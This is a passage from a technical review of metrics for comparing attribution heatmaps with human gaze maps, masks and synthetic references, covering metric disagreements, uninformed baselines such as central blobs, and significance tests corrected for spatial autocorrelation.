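On the buildings, all four scores largely agree. On SALICON, Pearson and SIM agree with each other, as do AUC and NSS, but the two pairs are almost unrelated. The class-specific method that the paper proposes still comes first or joint first on every score, so the choice of score doesn't affect the main conclusion. It does affect how AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, ranks. AttnLRP is close behind the proposed method by Pearson (0.673) and level with it by SIM (0.716), but it comes last by AUC (0.494) and NSS (−0.053), where it does no better than chance.

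Ayyar and colleagues suggest that AUC and NSS are lower on SALICON because its images contain several objects, while the high Pearson and SIM values show that their methods capture the overall distribution of attention. That might explain lower values, but it can hardly explain a negative NSS alongside a correlation of 0.67. Suppose the places where people looked are random draws from a gaze map Q that sums to one, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over its n pixels. If P̄ is the attribution map after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then

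expected NSS = Σ P̄ᵢQᵢ = Σ P̄ᵢ(Qᵢ − μ) = n × r × σ = r × σ/μ

The second step holds because the values of P̄ sum to zero, and the last step holds because μ = 1/n. NSS should therefore have the same sign as the Pearson correlation r, and should rank methods in the same order for a given image.

AttnLRP's correlations had a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so nearly all of them must have been positive. The negative NSS therefore suggests that the two pairs of scores were calculated from differently prepared data. For example, the researchers may have removed the signs of the attributions for only some of the scores, or the points used for AUC and NSS may not have matched the gaze maps. Reporting closely related scores together can expose such problems.

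#### One score against three

The relation between Pearson correlation and NSS holds well in the study by Wang and Vallejo, where the average NSS was between 1.9 and 2.0 times the average correlation for each of the four AI models they tested.

| Model | Pearson | NSS | AUC | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.77 |
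| Gemini Flash | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 2.02 |
| Claude | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 2.35 |

Gemini Pro is best by three scores and worst by Kullback-Leibler divergence, where lower is better. Wang and Vallejo conclude that it locates attention well but matches the distribution of attention less closely. Empty areas in its maps could also explain the high divergence. The researchers add 10⁻¹⁰ to every pixel to avoid dividing by zero. If a map's average value is about 0.1, every 1% of human gaze that falls in a completely empty area adds roughly 0.2 to the divergence. Five percent would account for the whole gap between Gemini Pro and GPT-4o, and a larger constant would shrink that gap. The three scores that favor Gemini Pro are also not three independent pieces of evidence, because NSS closely follows Pearson.

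#### Means and medians

Whether researchers report the mean or the median can matter as much as which score they use. Echevarrieta-Catalan and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ with maps of what people considered important. On the unmodified network, Grad-CAM was clearly better by mean Spearman correlation (0.37 against 0.13) and by the Dice coefficient (0.23 against 0.14). Grad-CAM++ was slightly better by mean SSIM (0.27 against 0.26), but Grad-CAM was better by median SSIM (0.23 against 0.18). A minority of images with very high scores must have raised the mean for Grad-CAM++, perhaps because the Grad-CAM++ map and the human map were both nearly empty over large areas.

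### The synthetic birds

Human gaze isn't ground truth for a model, so these disagreements don't show which score identifies the more faithful method. The synthetic framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues comes closer, because it derives its references from the trained model. The researchers followed recommendations from gaze research and chose SIM, Kullback-Leibler divergence and a version of AUC. These were the results for black-and-white silhouettes of the birds:

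| Method | SIM | AUC | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | 1.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1.91 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 1.92 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 1.22 |

LIME ranks last by SIM but first by the other two scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which keeps their attributions off the background and gives them a high AUC. But both methods distribute the credit wrongly among the parts of the bird, which lowers SIM. The high AUC is of little help to a user who wants to know whether the model relied on the wings or the beak, since the outline of the bird is already visible in the input.

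The ranking by SIM is fragile too. The three gradient-based methods at the top have standard deviations of about 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.49 for a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.38, so they must have scored close to 0 or close to 1 on most images. LIME has a standard deviation of only 0.16, so its scores were mediocre but fairly consistent. The gradient-based methods seem to have failed on more than half of the images, so a ranking by median SIM would probably put LIME first.

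Some of the paper's reasons for choosing these scores are mistaken. SIM ignores the cells' positions, just as correlation does, although the paper states that it preserves spatial structure. Only shuffled AUC penalises maps that favour the centre, but the paper attributes the low AUC of the gradient-based methods to such a penalty. The paper's version of AUC takes its unimportant pixels at random from the whole image, which approximates the ordinary AUC, as Bylinskii and colleagues explain.

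Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also turned the outlines of the birds into time series and built a separate task with a table of three features. In both cases, SIM and Kullback-Leibler divergence ranked all the methods in the same order. For the table, Gradient had the highest SIM, at 0.98, and the next best method reached 0.78.

Gradient's win depends heavily on the reference. The researchers calculated the reference by lowering one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range and recording the change in the output. This approximates the slope of the output with respect to each feature, so the reference measures sensitivity, which is also what Gradient calculates. If the reference had measured contributions from a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients might well have won by both scores.

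## How much correlation can a map reach without information about the case?

A map can score far above 0 without any information about the case, even though random noise has an average correlation of 0 with any reference. A score above 0 therefore does not necessarily show that an attribution method found something. Suppose the true cells on the 10 × 10 grid form a 4 × 4 block that is never more than one row and one column away from the centre, with all nine positions equally likely. A fixed map that marks the central 4 × 4 block then has an average correlation of 0.64 with the reference.

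Photographs have a similar bias, because photographers tend to put the main subject in the middle and viewers tend to look there. To measure how much this bias raises a map's score, Bylinskii and colleagues tested two baselines on their 300 photographs. One was a smooth central blob stretched to the proportions of the image, and the other was the gaze map of another photograph chosen at random. For comparison, they also scored one viewer's gaze map against that of all the other viewers.

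| Map | Pearson | AUC | SIM | Earth mover's distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 3.48 |
| Central blob | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 3.72 |
| Another photograph's gaze map | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 4.59 |
| Uniform map | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 6.35 |

(The uniform map probably had random values drawn from a uniform distribution, as one of the paper's captions indicates. With the same value everywhere, its Pearson correlation would be undefined.)

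The central blob is the same for every photograph, yet its correlation is over 70% of a real viewer's. The two have almost the same AUC, and the blob has a higher SIM. Even the uniform map has a SIM of 0.33. Researchers therefore need to score uninformed maps with the same measure they use for the attribution methods.

Another uninformed map could probably score higher than the blob. Suppose each gaze map is the sum of a pattern common to all photographs and an unrelated pattern specific to that photograph. Since two photographs' maps have a correlation of 0.20, the common pattern would account for 20% of the variance in each map and have a correlation of √0.20 ≈ 0.45 with it. The average of many other photographs' gaze maps should come close to that correlation.

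Ayyar and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.49 between attribution maps and human gaze. These are hard to judge without knowing how a central blob would score on the same photographs. Its score could be higher or lower than 0.38.

### Heatmaps for detecting AI images

Central blobs can also do well against masks. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews, where a fake picture of a damaged product can get someone a refund. They wanted to give moderators a heatmap as evidence for each verdict, so they compared 15 attribution methods with three maps that don't use the detector: random noise, a central blob and an edge map of the photograph, like those in *XAI-TRIS*.

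They used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region, each with a mask of the region the tool was asked to change, and 60 photographs that were entirely AI-generated. They scored the maps by mass share, the pointing game and average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, instead of correlation. They also ran a deletion test, with blurring instead of removal, and measured the average drop in the detector's score. The last column shows, for the edited photographs, how much larger this drop was than the drop for random noise.

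| Map | Average precision | Pointing game | Mass share | Extra drop in detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.168 | – |
| Central blob | 0.462 | 0.560 | 0.216 | 0.037 (not significant) |
| Edge map | 0.380 | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.015 (not significant) |
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.440 | 0.226 | 0.155 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.605 | 0.287 | 0.176 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.161 | −0.002 (not significant) |

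The proposed region ensemble combines three methods that work on connected groups of similar pixels. It has the highest average precision, but its lead over the central blob is too small to be meaningful. The 95% intervals are 0.425 to 0.506 for the ensemble and 0.420 to 0.504 for the blob.

The blob also scores much higher than occlusion on average precision. Yet blurring the regions that occlusion highlights strongly affects the detector, while blurring the centre has no clear effect. On the entirely generated photographs, blurring the centre affected the detector less than blurring random regions did. The faithfulness test may favour occlusion somewhat, because occlusion also works by blurring. With an earlier version of the detector, filling the regions with an average colour instead of blurring them turned the advantage of the region-based methods into a disadvantage.

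The blob did well partly because large edits nearly always cover the middle of the picture. On the eight photographs with the largest edits, it had an average precision of 0.925, compared with 0.743 for the region ensemble. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the ensemble did better, with 0.336 compared with 0.290 for the blob. A benchmark with only small edits would therefore have made the attribution method look better.

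Failing to beat an uninformed map doesn't prove that a method is bad, because even a perfect attribution method has little to find if the model barely responds to the edits. The earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of the methods beat random noise in the faithfulness test. With the later detector, 12 of the 15 methods did.

### Why smooth maps correlate by chance

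Uninformed maps score higher on average when both they and the ground truth tend to have high values near the centre. Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring cells to have similar values, widens the spread of scores instead. Pairs of unrelated smooth maps still have an average correlation of 0, but individual pairs can score far above or below it.

For example, suppose that two unrelated maps of 100 cells each consist of the same four blocks of 25 cells, and that all cells in a block have the same value. Each map then contains only four independent values. The standard significance test for a correlation calculates

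t = r × √[ (n − 2) / (1 − r²) ]

where n is the number of independent pairs of values. If r is 0.5 and a researcher counts all 100 cells, t is 5.7 and the p-value is about 0.0000001. (The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from 0 if the maps are unrelated.) With the correct n of 4, t is 0.82 and the p-value is 0.50.

If the four values are normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so half of all unrelated pairs have correlations beyond ±0.5. The test with n = 100 has a threshold of ±0.197 for significance at the 5% level, so it would give a false positive for 80% of unrelated pairs instead of 5%.

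Most maps vary gradually, so counting their cells doesn't give the number of independent values. In *Assessing the Significance of Global and Local Correlations under Spatial Autocorrelation*, Viladomat, Mazumder and colleagues (2014) simulated two unrelated smooth maps of 10,201 cells each, which happened to have a correlation of 0.3. The standard test gave a p-value of practically 0. Simulating many more unrelated pairs of the same kind gave the correct p-value, 0.16, which is about what the standard test would give for 23 independent pairs of values. With so few independent values, the standard test on all 10,201 cells would find a significant correlation in more than nine out of ten pairs of unrelated maps.

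### The effective sample size

In 1989, Clifford, Richardson and Hémon proposed a correction that replaces the number of cells with an effective sample size. Richardson (1989), in *Processus spatialement dépendants*, explains the calculation:

1. Group all pairs of cells by the distance between them, including each cell paired with itself.
2. In each group k, multiply the two cells' deviations from the map's mean and average the products. Do this separately for each map to get C_X(k) and C_Y(k).
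3. Estimate how much the correlation would vary between unrelated maps:

σ_r² = Σ_k N_k C_X(k) C_Y(k) / (N² s_X² s_Y²)

4. Calculate the effective sample size, M = 1 + 1/σ_r², and use it as n in the standard test.

Here N is the number of cells, N_k is the number of pairs in group k, counted in both orders, and s_X² and s_Y² are the variances of the two maps.

The formula multiplies the autocorrelations of the two maps, so chance correlations are large only if both maps are smooth. If one map is pure noise, its C(k) is close to 0 at every nonzero distance, and M is close to the number of cells. A smooth Grad-CAM heatmap is therefore much more likely than a noisy gradient map to correlate highly with a smooth gaze map by chance.

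Dutilleul refined the correction in 1993 to account for the subtraction of each map's mean, which uses up one independent value. Osorio, Vallejos and Cuevas (2016), in *SpatialPack*, use this version in their software:

σ_r² = tr(BΣ_X BΣ_Y) / [ tr(BΣ_X) × tr(BΣ_Y) ]

Σ_X and Σ_Y contain the covariances between all cells of each map, B is the matrix that subtracts the mean, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For the four blocks, this gives (3 × 25²) / (3 × 25)² = 1/3, so M is exactly 4. Without the mean subtraction, M would be 5 and the p-value would be 0.39 instead of 0.50. The difference is negligible when M is large.

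In Richardson's simulations, the corrected test had a false-positive rate close to the intended one unless it used too few distance groups. But the method assumes normally distributed values, while many attribution maps have a few large values and many near zero. Grouping pairs by distance also assumes that the map is equally smooth everywhere. ESSE, a software package for brain maps, includes a version for maps whose smoothness varies by location.

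The calculation can be slow because a 224 × 224 image has about 1.3 billion pairs of pixels. Shrinking the maps first solves this and loses little information if they are smooth.

### Random maps with the same smoothness

Another way to find the range of chance correlations is to generate many random maps that are as smooth as the real one. Viladomat and colleagues do this by shuffling the values of one map, which destroys any relation to the other map but also makes the shuffled map rough. They then smooth it by different amounts and keep the version where differences between cells grow with distance most as they do in the original. They rescale this version, add noise to match the original's fine-scale variation, and correlate it with the other map. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of random maps whose correlation is at least as far from 0 as the real map's.

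They applied this test to maps of biodiversity and remoteness from cities in the tropical forests of the Americas. The correlation was 0.224 across nearly 20,000 locations. The standard test gave a p-value of practically 0, but the new test gave 0.057, slightly too high to be significant by the usual threshold.

*A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) reports a similar difference for five social statistics from regions of France. Six of the ten correlations between them were significant at the 5% level in a test that shuffled the regions without regard to their neighbours. Only two remained significant when the random maps had the same autocorrelation as the real ones.

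#### Rotating brain maps

Brain researchers often correlate maps of the cortex, for example to find out whether a disease thins the areas that have many receptors of a certain type. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* notes that nearby areas of the cortex tend to be similar. Researchers therefore need a test that takes this smoothness into account, and they usually use the spin test, which *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* describes. They project the cortex onto a sphere and rotate one map by a random amount. Each area then takes the value of the nearest rotated area, and the researchers correlate the result with the other map.

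*Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth* uses 10,000 such rotations. According to *Transcriptional cartography integrates multiscale biology of the human cortex*, the spin test is the most effective way to limit false positives when maps are very smooth.

Rotating a spherical map keeps its shapes almost intact, which shuffling and smoothing cannot do. Flat images can't be rotated this way, but researchers can shift them so that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

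However, rotating or shifting a map also removes its bias towards a particular place. Suppose the true 4 × 4 block on the 10 × 10 grid is one column off-centre, and the attribution map marks the central block, as it would for any image. Only 5 of the 100 possible shifts score at least as well, so the p-value is 0.05. The agreement looks significant, although the map contains no information about the case.

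#### Swapping the references

Swapping references between cases avoids this problem, because the references of other cases are usually just as smooth and have high values in the same places. A researcher first calculates the average correlation between each attribution map and its own reference. The researcher then assigns the references to the wrong cases at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. If the original average is higher than nearly all the others, the maps contain information about the individual cases.

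This test counts cases instead of pixels, but the cases may not be independent either. In the AI-image study, the full set of 368 edited photographs used only 217 different backgrounds. Grouping photographs by background widened the confidence intervals by 5% to 64%.

### What does "significant" mean in the sea-temperature study?

Krell and colleagues report that nearly all correlations with the true contributions in their superpixel experiment were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.1. They don't name the test or state its null hypothesis (the assumption that a significant result is evidence against), so the result is hard to interpret.

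If the paper used the standard test and treated the 460 cells as independent, any correlation above 0.08 would count as significant at p < 0.1. But the input maps and the true contributions are both smooth, so nearby cells tend to have similar values. If the cells amounted to only ten independent groups, the correlation would have to exceed 0.55. The same cutoff applies to the roughly ten superpixels of the largest size, and it would be higher if they were correlated with each other. A p-value threshold of 0.1 is also lenient, since one in ten unrelated pairs would pass even a correctly calibrated test.

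A better null hypothesis would be that the attribution map is unrelated to the true contributions but just as smooth. Krell and colleagues could test this by simulation, because they generated both the inputs and the functions. For each input, they could draw new random functions of the same kind and correlate the resulting contributions with the attribution map. The scores for networks trained on a million samples were so high that most would probably pass this test, but the scores for networks trained on 1,000 samples are less certain to pass.

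Even that test wouldn't show that an attribution map contains information about the individual input. In a simpler benchmark, each cell has one random slope for warm values and another, unrelated slope for cold values. A cell whose function rises in both directions from zero always makes a positive contribution, whether it is warm or cold, so the true contributions for two unrelated inputs correlate at about 1/π = 0.32 on average. The average of the contributions over many inputs would correlate at about √0.32 = 0.56 with those for any single input. A map could therefore score 0.56 with correct information about the function and none about the input.

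### Reporting a score with its baselines

Different uninformed maps rule out different explanations for a high score, so it helps to report more than one.

| Uninformed map | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| Central blob | The references cluster in the middle |
| Average reference of the other cases | The position of the important cells is predictable |
| Edge map of the image | The references follow visible outlines |
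| Attribution map of another case | The method gives similar maps for every case |
| Attribution map of a model with random weights | The score doesn't depend on what the model learned |

Kuturin and colleagues accept an attribution method only if it clearly beats the best uninformed map. They subtract the uninformed map's score from the method's score on each image and require the 95% interval of the average difference to lie entirely above 0. Comparing image by image is more precise than comparing two separate averages, because some images are easier than others for every map.

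#### How high can a score go?

For human references, the highest possible score depends on how much people agree with each other. Suppose each person's gaze map is the sum of a pattern that everyone shares and independent individual differences. If the maps of two people have an average correlation of r₁, a perfect map of the shared pattern would have a correlation of about

√[ n r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) r₁) ]

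with the combined map of n people. In the study by Bylinskii and colleagues, one viewer's map had a correlation of 0.53 with the combined map of the other 38, which implies an r₁ of about 0.30. The highest score a perfect map could expect is then:

| People in the reference | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 39 | 0.97 |

Bylinskii and colleagues estimated the limit for infinitely many viewers in another way. They used one group's gaze to predict the gaze of another group of equal size, increased the size of both groups from 1 to 19 viewers, and fitted a curve to the results. The estimated limit was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.18, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

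The same formula applies to calculated references with random errors. The two sets of Shapley values by Papillon and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.88, so even a perfect attribution map would score about √0.88 = 0.94 against either set.

With a baseline and a ceiling, a researcher can express a score as a share of the distance between them:

adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

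With the central blob as the baseline and a ceiling of 1, the adjusted score for the single viewer in the gaze study is (0.53 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.24. Studies should still report the raw scores, because the adjusted score depends on the choice of baseline. A ceiling based on human agreement applies only to plausibility, not to faithfulness.
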